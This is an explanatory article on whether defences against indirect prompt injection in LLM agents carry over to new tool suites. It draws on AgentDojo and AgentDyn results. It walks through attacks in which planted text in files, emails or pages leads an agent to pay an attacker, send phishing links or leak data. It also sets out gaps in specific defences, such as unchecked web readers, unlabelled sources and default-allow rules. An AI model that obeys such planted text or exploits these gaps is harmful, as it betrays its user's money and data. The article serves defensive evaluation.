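# Do defences against prompt injection carry over to new tools?

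## What is a tool suite, and what would it mean for a defence to transfer?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions that do things like read an inbox or send a payment. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model as text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a tool will return, such as an email the agent will open or a web page it will visit, and the agent may carry them out as though they came from its user.

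Researchers have also proposed many defences against prompt injection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences that had appeared by October 2025. Researchers usually test a defence on a few simulated sets of tools. Companies then connect their agents to other tools, such as a customer database or a web shop, where the test results may not hold. A defence that protects a simulated bank account might let attacks through in the shop, or it might stop the agent from selling anything.

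### One run of an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a text file. The agent starts with a system prompt from its developer, a description of the available tools, and the user's request. It writes a call to the file-reading tool. The software runs the call and adds the contents of the file to everything the model has read so far. The model finds the payee and the amount and writes a second call, this time to the payment tool. The agent repeats this cycle until the task is done. Wang and colleagues describe the cycle in six steps, two of them optional (fetching background documents and reasoning before acting).

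Now suppose an attacker has added a passage to the file, below the amount due, telling the agent to send money to a different account. If the model follows it, it will next call the payment tool with the attacker's account as the recipient. No software has malfunctioned, the user did give the agent the power to make payments, and the call has the right form. The agent may also pay the real bill, which would leave the user little reason to check.

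The file-reading tool in this run is a source, a tool whose output may contain an attacker's text. The payment tool is a sink, a tool that can do harm when called. For an injection to do harm, the model must read the attacker's text from a source and then call a sink because of it.

It can run through the model because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the model processes the system prompt, the request and the tool output as a single sequence. Developers put markers between these parts, but planted text can still pass for a trusted instruction. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), this is an old weakness in computer security, in which a system that does not keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data eventually follows instructions in the data.

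### AgentDojo and its four suites

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one test bed, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated environments filled with invented data. The workspace environment has email, a calendar and a cloud drive. The Slack environment has team messages, web pages and files. In the travel environment the agent looks up and reserves hotels, restaurants, flights and rental cars, and in the banking environment it makes transfers and summarises statements. Each environment has a state, such as the contents of the inbox or the account balance, which the tools read and change.

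A tool suite consists of the tools, the environment behind them, the tasks that users set and the goals that attackers pursue. In the Slack suite, for instance, one user task is to invite a new colleague whose email address is on her website, and one attacker goal is to send a phishing link to another member of the team. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, and each pair is one attack case. The Banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, so it has 144 cases.

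| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals at release | Attack cases at release | Attack cases in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| All four | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Debenedetti and colleagues give the total number of tools as 70 in their overview of the suites and 74 in their main text. The four suites add up to 74, but readers will see both figures in later work.

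The case count grew because Workspace went from 6 attacker goals to 14, and 40 times 14 is 560. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a later study that uses the same suites, gives the figure of 14. Some of the new goals came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an extended copy of the test bed with added attacks that steal user data in bulk. AgentDojo's maintainers then added those attacks to the original. The other three suites kept their old counts.

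An AgentDojo score averaged over all attack cases now mostly reflects the workspace suite, which supplies 59% of the cases in version 1.2.1, up from 38% in 2024. In *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 26.7% of the time overall when the only protection was repeating the user's request. The rate was 11.8% in workspace, 39.6% in banking, 42.1% in travel and 67.6% in Slack. An average that weighted the four suites equally would be about 40%.

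Debenedetti and colleagues also found Slack much worse in 2024, when attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases. They suggest this is because attackers in that suite control a large part of what the tools return. If they are right, how hard an agent is to defend depends a good deal on its tools, even before anyone adds a defence.

An attack can test the agent only if the agent reads it, so the test bed plants its text where the agent will look. Every user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which the software uses to work out which emails, files or pages the task requires. It plants the text in those, in places where the designers thought an outsider could plausibly write.

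After each run, one function inspects the agent's answer and the changes in the environment to check whether the agent did what the user wanted. Another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as sending an email or moving money. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected the use of a language model as judge, as in some earlier benchmarks, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further check, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task. If the agent cannot complete the task even then, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence that a defence worked.

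AgentDojo's suites are still fairly simple. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer benchmark with its own suites, reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks force the agent to change its plan based on what it reads. In the rest, such as paying the bill, the request alone is enough to predict the tool calls. This makes the tasks easier to handle for any defence that holds the agent to its first plan.

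### Four families of defence

Li and colleagues sort defences into four families, according to what the defender changes.

Prompting defences add text to what the model reads. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, and Spotlighting puts special marks around tool output to help the model treat it as data.

Filtering defences place a separate detector between the tool and the agent. The detector checks each tool result for planted instructions. If it finds any, it typically discards the result or ends the run, though a few newer filters try to remove only the passage containing them.

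Training-based defences change the agent's model. Developers fine-tune it on examples that contain injections until it answers the user's request and ignores instructions in the data. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, was trained this way.

System-level defences leave the model unchanged and limit what its tool calls can do. AgentDojo's tool filter has the model pick the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, then removes the rest. CaMeL, a stricter design, turns the user's request into a fixed program and controls which data may flow into which call.

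Authors draw the lines between these families differently. Peng and colleagues, for example, recognise only two groups and put filters in the system-level one, since a filter leaves the model unchanged. For transfer to new tools, a defence's family matters less than how much information about the tools it needs in advance, which varies within families as well as between them.

### What the scores measure

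The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. It is measured in runs without an attack, to show how much a defence reduces it in normal use, and in runs with an attack, to show whether the agent can still complete the user's tasks when someone has tampered with its data.

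Utility under attack and ASR can both be high at once. In the Slack suite, the Qwen model that Peng and colleagues tested without added training completed the user's task in 72.4% of attacked runs and the attacker's goal in 67.6%. Those figures add up to 140%, so in at least 40% of the runs the agent must have done both. (The original AgentDojo paper defines utility under attack more strictly, as the user's task done with no harmful side effects. A reader comparing two papers should check which definition is in force.)

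The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. AgentDojo runs each attack once. When CAISI repeated attacks 25 times for five attacker goals against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

A low ASR on its own is weak evidence of a good defence, because an agent that can't complete many tasks will rarely complete the attacker's. Among the undefended models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, Command R+ had one of the lowest ASRs, under 1%, but it also completed only a quarter of the user tasks when nobody was attacking it. GPT-4o completed 69% and had an ASR of 47.7%. Command R+ had a low ASR mostly because it was too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions, not because its design was more secure.

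Defences can produce the same effect by over-blocking, which means stopping legitimate actions. Two early defences in AgentDojo brought the ASR for GPT-4o down to similar levels: about 8% for a detector that ended the run whenever it flagged something, and 7.5% for the tool filter. But the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 21% of user tasks under attack, compared with 56% with the tool filter and 50% with no defence.

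These are old results on an old model, but newer tests show the same problem. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports a test in which the detector PromptGuard discarded every email or document it flagged, along with the data the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent using it finished the user's task 16.19% of the time. Training can cause a similar failure if a model learns to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the version of Qwen with the lowest ASR, 0.7%, had been rewarded in training for resisting injections, and its utility without an attack had dropped from 92.8% to 82.5%. Some users would accept that loss, but they could not detect it from the ASR alone.

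### Transfer, and two ways to fail at it

A defence transfers if it keeps its security and usefulness on a suite it was not built for or tuned on. Testers call such a suite held-out.

A set of rules for the banking suite might permit payments only to people the user has named. If the agent is moved to Slack, those rules have no entry for the tool that sends messages, so the outcome depends on how the software treats unlisted tools. If it lets them run, the phishing link goes out to the colleague, and the defence leaks. If it refuses them, the link isn't sent, but neither is any message the user wanted to send, and the defence over-blocks. The same rules would therefore show a high ASR in a test with the first default and an ASR near zero with the second.

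So a tester who records only ASR may mistake the over-blocking for success, and one who records only utility may miss the leak. CaMeL was an extreme case of over-blocking on AgentDyn's new suites, where it let no attacks through and completed no user tasks. Wang and colleagues found a milder form in many defences, which do well on existing benchmarks because they suppress what the agent reads from its surroundings, including information that a realistic task would require.

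Testing whether a defence has transferred also requires running the agent with and without it on each suite and comparing the changes in ASR. Raw scores from two suites are not enough, because the undefended agent's ASR can differ between them. For the Qwen model, an ASR of 12% with a defence would be a large improvement in Slack but no improvement in workspace, where the undefended model starts at 11.8%.

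Peng and colleagues' training method, SecOPD, uses text examples without tool calls, so all four AgentDojo suites are new to it. It lowered the overall attack success rate from 26.7% to 4.7%, but the rate with the defence was 0.5% in workspace and 24.8% in Slack. In Slack, the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 72.4% to 50.5%. The defence still reduced successful attacks in Slack by a wide margin, but it helped less there than the overall figure suggests and came with a greater loss of completed tasks.

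Attackers may have less trouble with new tools than defenders do. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the workspace tasks. On workspace tasks they had set aside, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. The same attacks also worked in the other three environments.

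## Where in a defence do tool names and argument shapes hide?

A defence can depend on particular tools in several places. A written rule may name the payment tool, and a trained detector may have one input for each tool in its training data. Labels on data are a less visible case, because someone has to decide in advance that, say, the body of an email is untrusted. All of these are lists, usually made before a company connects new tools.

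When an agent calls a tool that is missing from the list, a default-deny defence refuses the call unless a rule permits it, while a default-allow defence runs the call unless a rule forbids it. Some defences instead let a language model or the user decide. A trained detector produces a score even for tools that were not in its training data.

### Progent and the tool filter

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that checks each tool call before it runs. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it under certain conditions, and sets a fallback for blocked calls, such as an error message to the agent or a question to the user. The conditions apply to the tool's arguments and can compare numbers, match text against a pattern, or check a list's length or one of its items. For example, a rule for a payment tool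 could allow transfers of up to 100 euros to a single account.

When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules that name the tool, trying forbidding rules before allowing ones. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If no rule names the tool, or the arguments satisfy none of the rules, Progent blocks the call by default.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every possible request, so Shi and colleagues have a language model do it. The model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes rules for that one task before the agent has read any outside text. In their running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial rules permit only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes rules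 for three more tools. One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule names the tool that sends email, so Progent blocks the call.

If a policy can expand during a run, an attacker could cause it to expand. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If the proposed policy would permit any call that the current one does not, it needs approval. Developers can leave that approval to a person or automate it.

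In this mode, Progent does not reuse a fixed list across suites. A new tool gets a rule if the model identifies it as necessary for the task, but that rule may be too loose or too tight. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's loss of utility on AgentDyn to the difficulty of assigning accurate policies over larger tool sets.

Progent reintroduces fixed lists through what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write by hand and which take precedence over the generated rules. For AgentDojo, they wrote one that allows non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. Someone had to sort AgentDojo's tools to write that policy, and would have to do the same for the next suite. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on its hand-written policies being correct and complete.

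The tool filter is a cruder way to restrict an agent to its task. The model chooses its tools before it reads any outside text. It chooses from whatever tools the developer has connected, so the filter needs no prepared list either. The agent can't use any other tool for the rest of the run, even if it later discovers that it needs one. The filter also doesn't restrict the arguments passed to the chosen tools, so if the agent has the payment tool in order to pay a bill, an attacker can use that tool to send money elsewhere. Shi and colleagues blame this coarseness for both the filter's lost utility and the attacks it lets through.

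### CaMeL's plan and policies

Google DeepMind's CaMeL design uses one list for each request and another for the tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

A planning model reads this request, but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has a second, "quarantined" model extract Bob's address, and passes the address to the email tool. Only tools in the program can run. The quarantined model has no tools of its own, so text planted in the email cannot add a step. The planted text can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address.

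To catch that, the software running the program records where each value came from and who may read it. It also runs a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this policy as a Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their recorded origins, and returns "allow" or "deny". In Willison's example, the agent may always read the latest email but may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

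CaMeL's planning model can use a new tool in a program as soon as it has the tool's description, but the policies are harder to carry over. A function that checks an email's recipient has to be written for the specific tool that sends email and the argument that holds the address. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL by default rejects any call whose arguments contain untrusted data, even indirectly. A new tool that falls under this default will run when all its arguments come from the user but fail when one comes from a web page, even if the user asked for exactly that. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark paper, leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each suite.

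Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. One of their sample policies requires that, on every path through the program, a call to `send_money` has neither a recipient nor an amount from untrusted data. A program that never calls `send_money` satisfies this automatically, even if it moves money with a tool of another name. The same is true of any rule of the form "if the agent calls this tool, then …", so a set of such rules amounts to default-allow unless something else catches the remaining calls. (In this case CaMeL's own checks still apply when the program runs.)

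Small differences in a name can matter too. A sample rule in *CaMeLoT* refers to `send_direct_msg`, while a sample program calls `send_direct_message`. The shorter name is probably an abbreviation, but software that compared the two names letter by letter would never apply the rule to that call.

### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of the two.

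If the planning model read untrusted text, everything it did next would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To extract information from the text, the planning model can call a quarantined model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

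Tool names appear in the policies. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues listed a policy for each of 27 tools in a table. Twenty-one tools, including those for payments and password changes, may run only if the decision to call them came from a trusted context. Another five, including the one that sends email, may run if the context is trusted or every recipient is allowed to read the data. The remaining tool, which adds participants to a calendar event, requires both.

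AgentDojo has 74 tools, and those without an entry in the table appear to run unchecked. In the paper's worked examples, the agent uses unlisted tools to list Slack channels, read their messages and fetch hotel reviews. This is usually sensible because reading rarely does harm, but the tool that reads web pages is also unlisted and can send data out.

The policy that requires a trusted context, as Costa and colleagues tested it, ignores the labels on a tool call's arguments. This makes it easy to apply to new tools, since it works the same way whether a tool takes one recipient or twenty. It is also weaker, because untrusted data can still fill in an argument. In one worked example, the agent adds Alice to a Slack channel whose name is untrusted, and the policy allows the call. The policy on readers does depend on argument shape, because the software must find an email's recipients or a group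 chat's members before it can compare them with the permitted readers.

The labels also depend on a list of untrusted fields. AgentDojo does not provide labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attack tasks targets it. For instance, if an attack uses the body of any email, the bodies of all emails are marked untrusted. They did this to get a clear baseline, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But the defence was then tested on the same attacks that had determined its labels, and a new suite of tools would not come with attacks that show where attackers might write.

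### Sending doubtful calls to a judge

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) tries to avoid hand-written policies by learning from an agent's earlier, legitimate runs. A classifier compares each proposed action with those runs and labels it as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. If the action is ambiguous, the system checks whether it has seen the argument values before and whether they come from trusted sources. Anything still undecided goes to a language model, which judges whether the action fits the user's request. A new tool has no history, so its calls may well reach this last step. The model's answer may be right, but unlike a fixed rule, it can vary with the wording of the request and the retrieved text.

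Sequeira and colleagues argue that the system extends to new tools without re-engineering, but it still depends on classifying each tool as trusted retrieval (such as the user's own contacts), untrusted retrieval (such as incoming email) or action (such as sending or deleting). The system evaluates only calls to action tools. They assume that attackers can insert text only into the output of untrusted retrieval tools. If someone misclassifies a new tool, the later layers cannot correct the mistake.

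### Lists inside trained models

Some detectors read a record of the agent's tool calls and estimate whether an attacker has hijacked it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, built one that counts how often a run uses each tool from the training data. When a run uses only new tools, every count is zero. The detector rescales each count against the training average, so it treats a row of zeros as below-average use of every known tool rather than as missing information. In their tests, this added a fixed amount to the score of every such run, enough to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by roughly five to seven.

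Another of their detectors reads the tool names in order and has a special input for unknown tools. No training run contained an unknown tool, so the detector could not learn what that input should mean. It still returns a score, which could cause a false alarm or a missed attack. No developer has chosen which of these errors to risk, as they would when writing a default rule for unknown tools.

Abbasi and colleagues use tool coverage to measure how much of a test falls outside a detector's list. Coverage is the share of test calls made to tools that appeared in harmless training runs. If a detector trained on banking and Slack is tested on a run with six Slack calls and four calendar calls, coverage is 60%. Because the measure counts calls, one new tool that the agent uses constantly lowers coverage more than several new tools that it rarely uses.

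Argument shapes can enter a detector's inputs in the same way. MCPShield, one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues review, can use as inputs a tool's name, a code computed from its arguments and the length of its response. Its developers found that these inputs led it to learn the signatures of tools in particular tasks.

Filters that scan tool output for planted instructions don't need tool names, and neither do agent models trained to ignore such instructions. Both depend instead on the kinds of text in their training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the training data for one filter, PIGuard, included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the InjecAgent benchmark. The training data presented them as short prompts, whereas the benchmark places them inside tool responses. Having seen the instructions did not help PIGuard find them in that setting (it caught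 52.1%, against 55.8% in the comparison). These defences could also miss instructions in a new tool's output if it looks unlike the training examples, and no rule would refuse the call.

### One banking rule and three other tools

Suppose a developer protects a banking agent with a single rule that it may send money only to a recipient the user has named. The rule uses the function `origin` to look up a value's provenance, the record of where it came from.

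```
check(tool, args):
    if tool == "send_money":
        if origin(args.recipient) == USER: allow
        else: deny
    else: DEFAULT
```

If text planted in a file tells the agent to pay a different account, the rule denies the payment because the new account number came from the file. It would also deny payment of a genuine bill whose account number appears only in the file. Costa and colleagues found a similar limit in FIDES, which blocks many of AgentDojo's banking tasks because they require the agent to follow instructions in a file. So the rule already blocks slightly too much in the suite the developer wrote it for.

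Now the developer gives the agent three more tools.

```
send_email(recipients=[...], body=...)
create_event(title=..., participants=[...])
read_webpage(url=...)
```

None of these calls is to `send_money`, so they all go straight to the last line and `origin` never runs. The developer could drop the tool's name and check any argument called `recipient`, but none of the new tools has one. The closest match is the email tool's `recipients`.

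After adding that name to the rule, the developer has to decide what the origin of a list is, which never came up in banking. Suppose the user asked the agent to write to Anna, and planted text makes it add a second address. The developer could write either of these conditions.

```
any(origin(r) == USER for r in args.recipients)   # true: allow
all(origin(r) == USER for r in args.recipients)   # false: deny
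```

Only `all` stops the email, and nothing in the original rule indicates which to use. If the tool has a separate field for people who receive a copy, that field needs a check too.

A calendar tool can leak data much as email can, because an invitation sends the event's title and description to every participant. This is easy to overlook because a calendar seems like private storage. A strict check would also obstruct legitimate requests. If a user asks the agent to invite everyone listed on a project page, the agent has to take the names from that page, and `origin` would report the page as their source.

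The web reader has no recipient, and a developer would probably think of it only as a source. But it is also a sink, because the agent must send a page's address to a server to fetch the page, and whoever runs the server can read any private data in that address. Costa and colleagues guard against a related leak by blocking outgoing messages that contain untrusted links, and they note that even a web search can have effects that outsiders observe, but their policy table has no entry for the web reader. Agent-Sentry would also leave a web reader unchecked if it were in the retrieval group. Accepting only addresses the user had typed would close the gap, but it would also prevent the agent from following links it found.

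The developer must also replace `DEFAULT` with a decision.

| Call | Does the rule check the destination? | If the default is allow | If the default is deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_money` | Yes | Only recipients the user named receive money | The same |
| `send_email` | No | An attacker's address can receive the email | The agent can't send any email |
| `create_event` | No | An attacker can receive an invitation | The agent can't create any events |
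| `read_webpage` | No | An address can carry data out | The agent can't read the web |

The rule is the same in both columns, so for the three new tools the default alone decides whether the defence leaks or over-blocks.

### When the missing tool is a source

Default-deny, where the software refuses every call without a rule, protects against unlisted sinks but can fail when a source's output has no label. Suppose a developer adds a tool for reading shared notes, with a rule that permits it but no label on its output. An attacker writes an account number in a note, and the agent passes it to `send_money`. That tool has a rule, so whether the payment goes through depends on how the developer phrased the rule's condition.

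```
origin(args.recipient) == USER            # unlabelled note: deny
origin(args.recipient) not in UNTRUSTED   # unlabelled note: allow
```

The upper condition requires a record that the value came from the user. The lower one requires only that nobody has marked the value's origin as untrusted, so it accepts values from any source that nobody has considered. The sample policies in *CaMeLoT* include both kinds. One requires that a user whom the agent removes be trusted, while the payment policy requires that the recipient and amount not be tainted. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the danger by treating the output of external tools as untrusted, so a problem would arise only if someone mistakenly counted a tool as trusted.

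An unlisted source can also do more damage than an unlisted sink, which under default-allow exposes only what that one tool can do. If FIDES treated the notes as trusted, it would not hide them in a variable. The planning model would read the attacker's text directly, and its context would still count as trusted. All 21 tools that require a trusted context would then be open to the attacker, including those for payments and password changes.

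The cautious alternative is to treat every unlabelled source as untrusted. This stops the leak, but the agent may be unable to act on anything it learns from a new tool until someone reviews it.

### The case for lists

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to use lists. Least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security, means giving a program only the permissions its task requires, so those permissions have to be specified. Shi and colleagues point out that sending email is legitimate when the user wants to update Alice, but can be a data leak when the user wants a summary of unread messages. A policy that allowed for every task would be too loose to stop attacks. On this view, a policy that doesn't fit another task or suite is working as intended.

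Sequeira and colleagues similarly argue that companies build most agents for a particular purpose, so an agent doesn't need every combination of its tools. For example, few users would ask an email agent to forward a message and then delete it, but an attacker might do so to hide a theft. If a company rarely changes its agent's tools, it can reasonably maintain a list and may never need the defence to transfer.

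Written rules are also predictable. Willison objects to detectors that catch 99% of attacks because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If a rule is given the correct provenance for a payment, no wording in the planted text can change the result.

When such a rule is missing, default-deny usually fails in a way that people can see and fix. The agent receives an error, the user notices that the task is unfinished, and a developer can add the tool. A leak, by contrast, may go unnoticed, particularly if the agent also completes the user's task.

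This argument works best for actions that can wait. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction, and Costa and colleagues count it among the tasks that FIDES should block. If the suspicion is correct, refusing leaves the account exposed. The software may also turn each refusal into a request for approval. Willison warns that users who see too many of these requests start to accept them all, and default-deny then gives little more protection than default-allow.

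## What happened when published defences were moved to new suites?

In 2026 Li and colleagues ran ten published defences on three suites newer than the defences. Most of the ten had done well on AgentDojo. On the new suites, almost all of them either blocked most of the user's work or let many attacks through.

### Three suites with less predictable tasks

The new benchmark, AgentDyn, runs on AgentDojo's software, and the same scripts can also run the four original suites. Its Daily Life suite has 27 tools for email, web pages, files, banking and a calendar. The GitHub suite (named after the site where programmers store and share code) has 34 tools and the Shopping suite has 39. Both use the same five applications as Daily Life, and each adds one more. Every suite has 20 user tasks. Daily Life has 10 attacker goals and the other two suites have 9 each. Pairing each task with each goal in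 its suite gives 560 attack cases.

In every task, the agent must change its plan because of something it reads and follow at least one helpful instruction. For instance, a payment above $500 triggers a message saying that the bank has emailed a one-time password. The agent then has to open the inbox, find the password and enter it, which are steps that the user's request doesn't mention. The tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's, averaging about seven tool calls across three applications, compared with 3.5 calls and 1.4 applications.

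AgentDojo has few helpful instructions, so a defence that discards every instruction in a tool result loses little there. In AgentDyn, the same defence would discard the message about the password, and the payment would fail.

Li and colleagues used each defence's official code or trained model, and attacked with a fixed, hand-written template that comes with AgentDojo. They made one change to the agents, adding an instruction to the system prompt to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because many had stopped to ask at steps such as the password check. This change removed a pause in which a real user might have noticed an attack.

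### Lost work and successful attacks

The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. ProtectAI is the same general kind of detector as PIGuard. DRIFT starts by writing a plan that limits which tools the agent may call and with what data. A language model then judges any departure from the plan.

| Defence | Utility, no attack (%) | Utility, under attack (%) | ASR (%) |
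|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tool filter | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |

The four defences that use controls outside the model to limit its tool calls blocked nearly all attacks, but they also prevented it from completing many tasks. With no defence and no attack, GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks. It completed 18 with DRIFT, five with the tool filter, four with Progent and none with CaMeL. The tool filter usually removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. Progent revises its rules during a run, but Li and colleagues found that its errors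 accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. With CaMeL, none of the twelve models they tried completed any tasks.

The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI did similar damage. Li and colleagues say this is because the filters could not distinguish helpful instructions from attacks.

The prompting defences failed in the opposite way. They preserved utility but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only about 7 to 10 percentage points. PromptGuard2 also let through more than a quarter of attacks on average, but it failed differently across suites. In Shopping it mainly over-blocked. It cut the ASR from 25.0% to 9.4%, but utility under attack fell from 48.9% to 6.1% because it discards whole tool results. In Daily Life it missed most of the injections, so the ASR fell only from 69.5% to 62.0%, and the agent still completed 38.5% of the user's tasks.

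Meta SecAlign performed best. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its ASR rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0%, while its utility under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%. The comparison omits the change in ASR for the undefended Llama 3.3 70B, so it doesn't show how much of the rise is a failure of Meta SecAlign's training.

On AgentDyn, the original Llama completed only 10% of tasks, against 55% for Meta SecAlign. The paper reports this improvement without explaining it. The difference in task completion makes the attack rates misleading. In Shopping, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time on Llama and 10.0% on Meta SecAlign. Llama's low rate probably reflects weakness, like that of Command R+ on AgentDojo, because it completed no shopping tasks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the training made things worse. In Daily Life, where Llama completed a fifth of the tasks, attacks succeeded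 28.5% of the time on Llama and 12.5% on Meta SecAlign.

### Were the new tools to blame?

The AgentDyn results don't show whether these defences failed because the tools were unfamiliar, since AgentDyn also changed the length of the tasks, the need to replan and the presence of helpful instructions. Its attacker goals are new, and its web pages are in realistic HTML instead of plain text. An attacker can write only in places like an advertising banner, whereas in AgentDojo the planted text may sit in the main body of a page.

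Separating these causes would require results for familiar tools with unpredictable tasks, and for new tools with predictable tasks. AgentDojo has only six tasks that require replanning, which is too few to test familiar tools with unpredictable tasks. AgentDyn has no predictable tasks, so it can't be used to test new tools with predictable ones.

There is some indirect evidence, and most of it points to the tasks. The tool filter chooses its tools early, so it would fail on the password example even if its developers had known every tool in the bank. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reran nine of the defences on both benchmarks with three other models. On AgentDojo, only DRIFT came close to the paper's own method, which the paper attributes to tasks short enough for an agent to foresee the steps. The paper also found that, with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, a single plan written at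 the start scored about 10% for planning effectiveness, while predictions renewed at every step scored about 66%.

*Kaer* (2026) has a more direct comparison, on a different benchmark with newer models. One of the defences tested, ControlValve, derives a fixed set of rules from the task description before the run. ControlValve had the lowest utility on two GPT-5.6 models and did worst on tasks whose requirements were unknown at the start. It completed more tasks with the rules switched off. The tools were the same in both versions, so the loss came mainly from enforcing rules written too early.

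In AgentDyn, the Daily Life suite has only the kinds of application that AgentDojo already covers, while the GitHub suite adds one that AgentDojo lacks. Tasks in the two suites are about the same length, and GPT-4o with no defence completes 55% in each. All three defences did slightly better in GitHub than in Daily Life. Progent completed 15% of tasks in GitHub and 5% in Daily Life, the tool filter 15% and 10%, and DRIFT 40% and 35%. All three did worst in Shopping, which has the most tools and the longest tasks. This is evidence against the idea that new applications caused most of the loss, but it is weak evidence, because each suite has only 20 tasks and a gap of 5 points is a single task.

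Task length affects results even without a defence. Under attack, GPT-4o completed every task that took two steps but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten. Attacks succeeded most often on tasks of around six steps, which is close to AgentDyn's average and well above AgentDojo's. Some of the rise in Meta SecAlign's attack success rate could therefore come from longer tasks.

CaMeL's zero is the most ambiguous result. Li and colleagues blame its fixed program, which cannot adapt to an open-ended task. But they describe no policies written for the new tools, and without those CaMeL's default could also have blocked many necessary calls. Either cause could have reduced utility to zero, and once one of them has done so, the other leaves no trace in the score. (Progent's hand-written policies raise a similar question.)

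Missing tool names can't explain the collapse of PIGuard and ProtectAI, though unfamiliar text might. The AgentDyn results are therefore strong evidence that a good AgentDojo score is a poor predictor of how much work a defence will allow elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that missing list entries caused the damage.

Three of the researchers behind AgentDyn had also helped develop PIGuard and DRIFT, so the results don't look like an attack on rival methods.

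### An old attack and older models

The fixed template is widely known, and Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to resist it, so they based their main comparison on older models. With no defence, the template succeeded in only 0.9% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% on GPT-5.1. Attacks they adapted by hand to each scenario succeeded slightly more often, at 3.0% and 5.6%. They accept that their attacks are weak against the latest models and describe the benchmark as mainly a test of usefulness.

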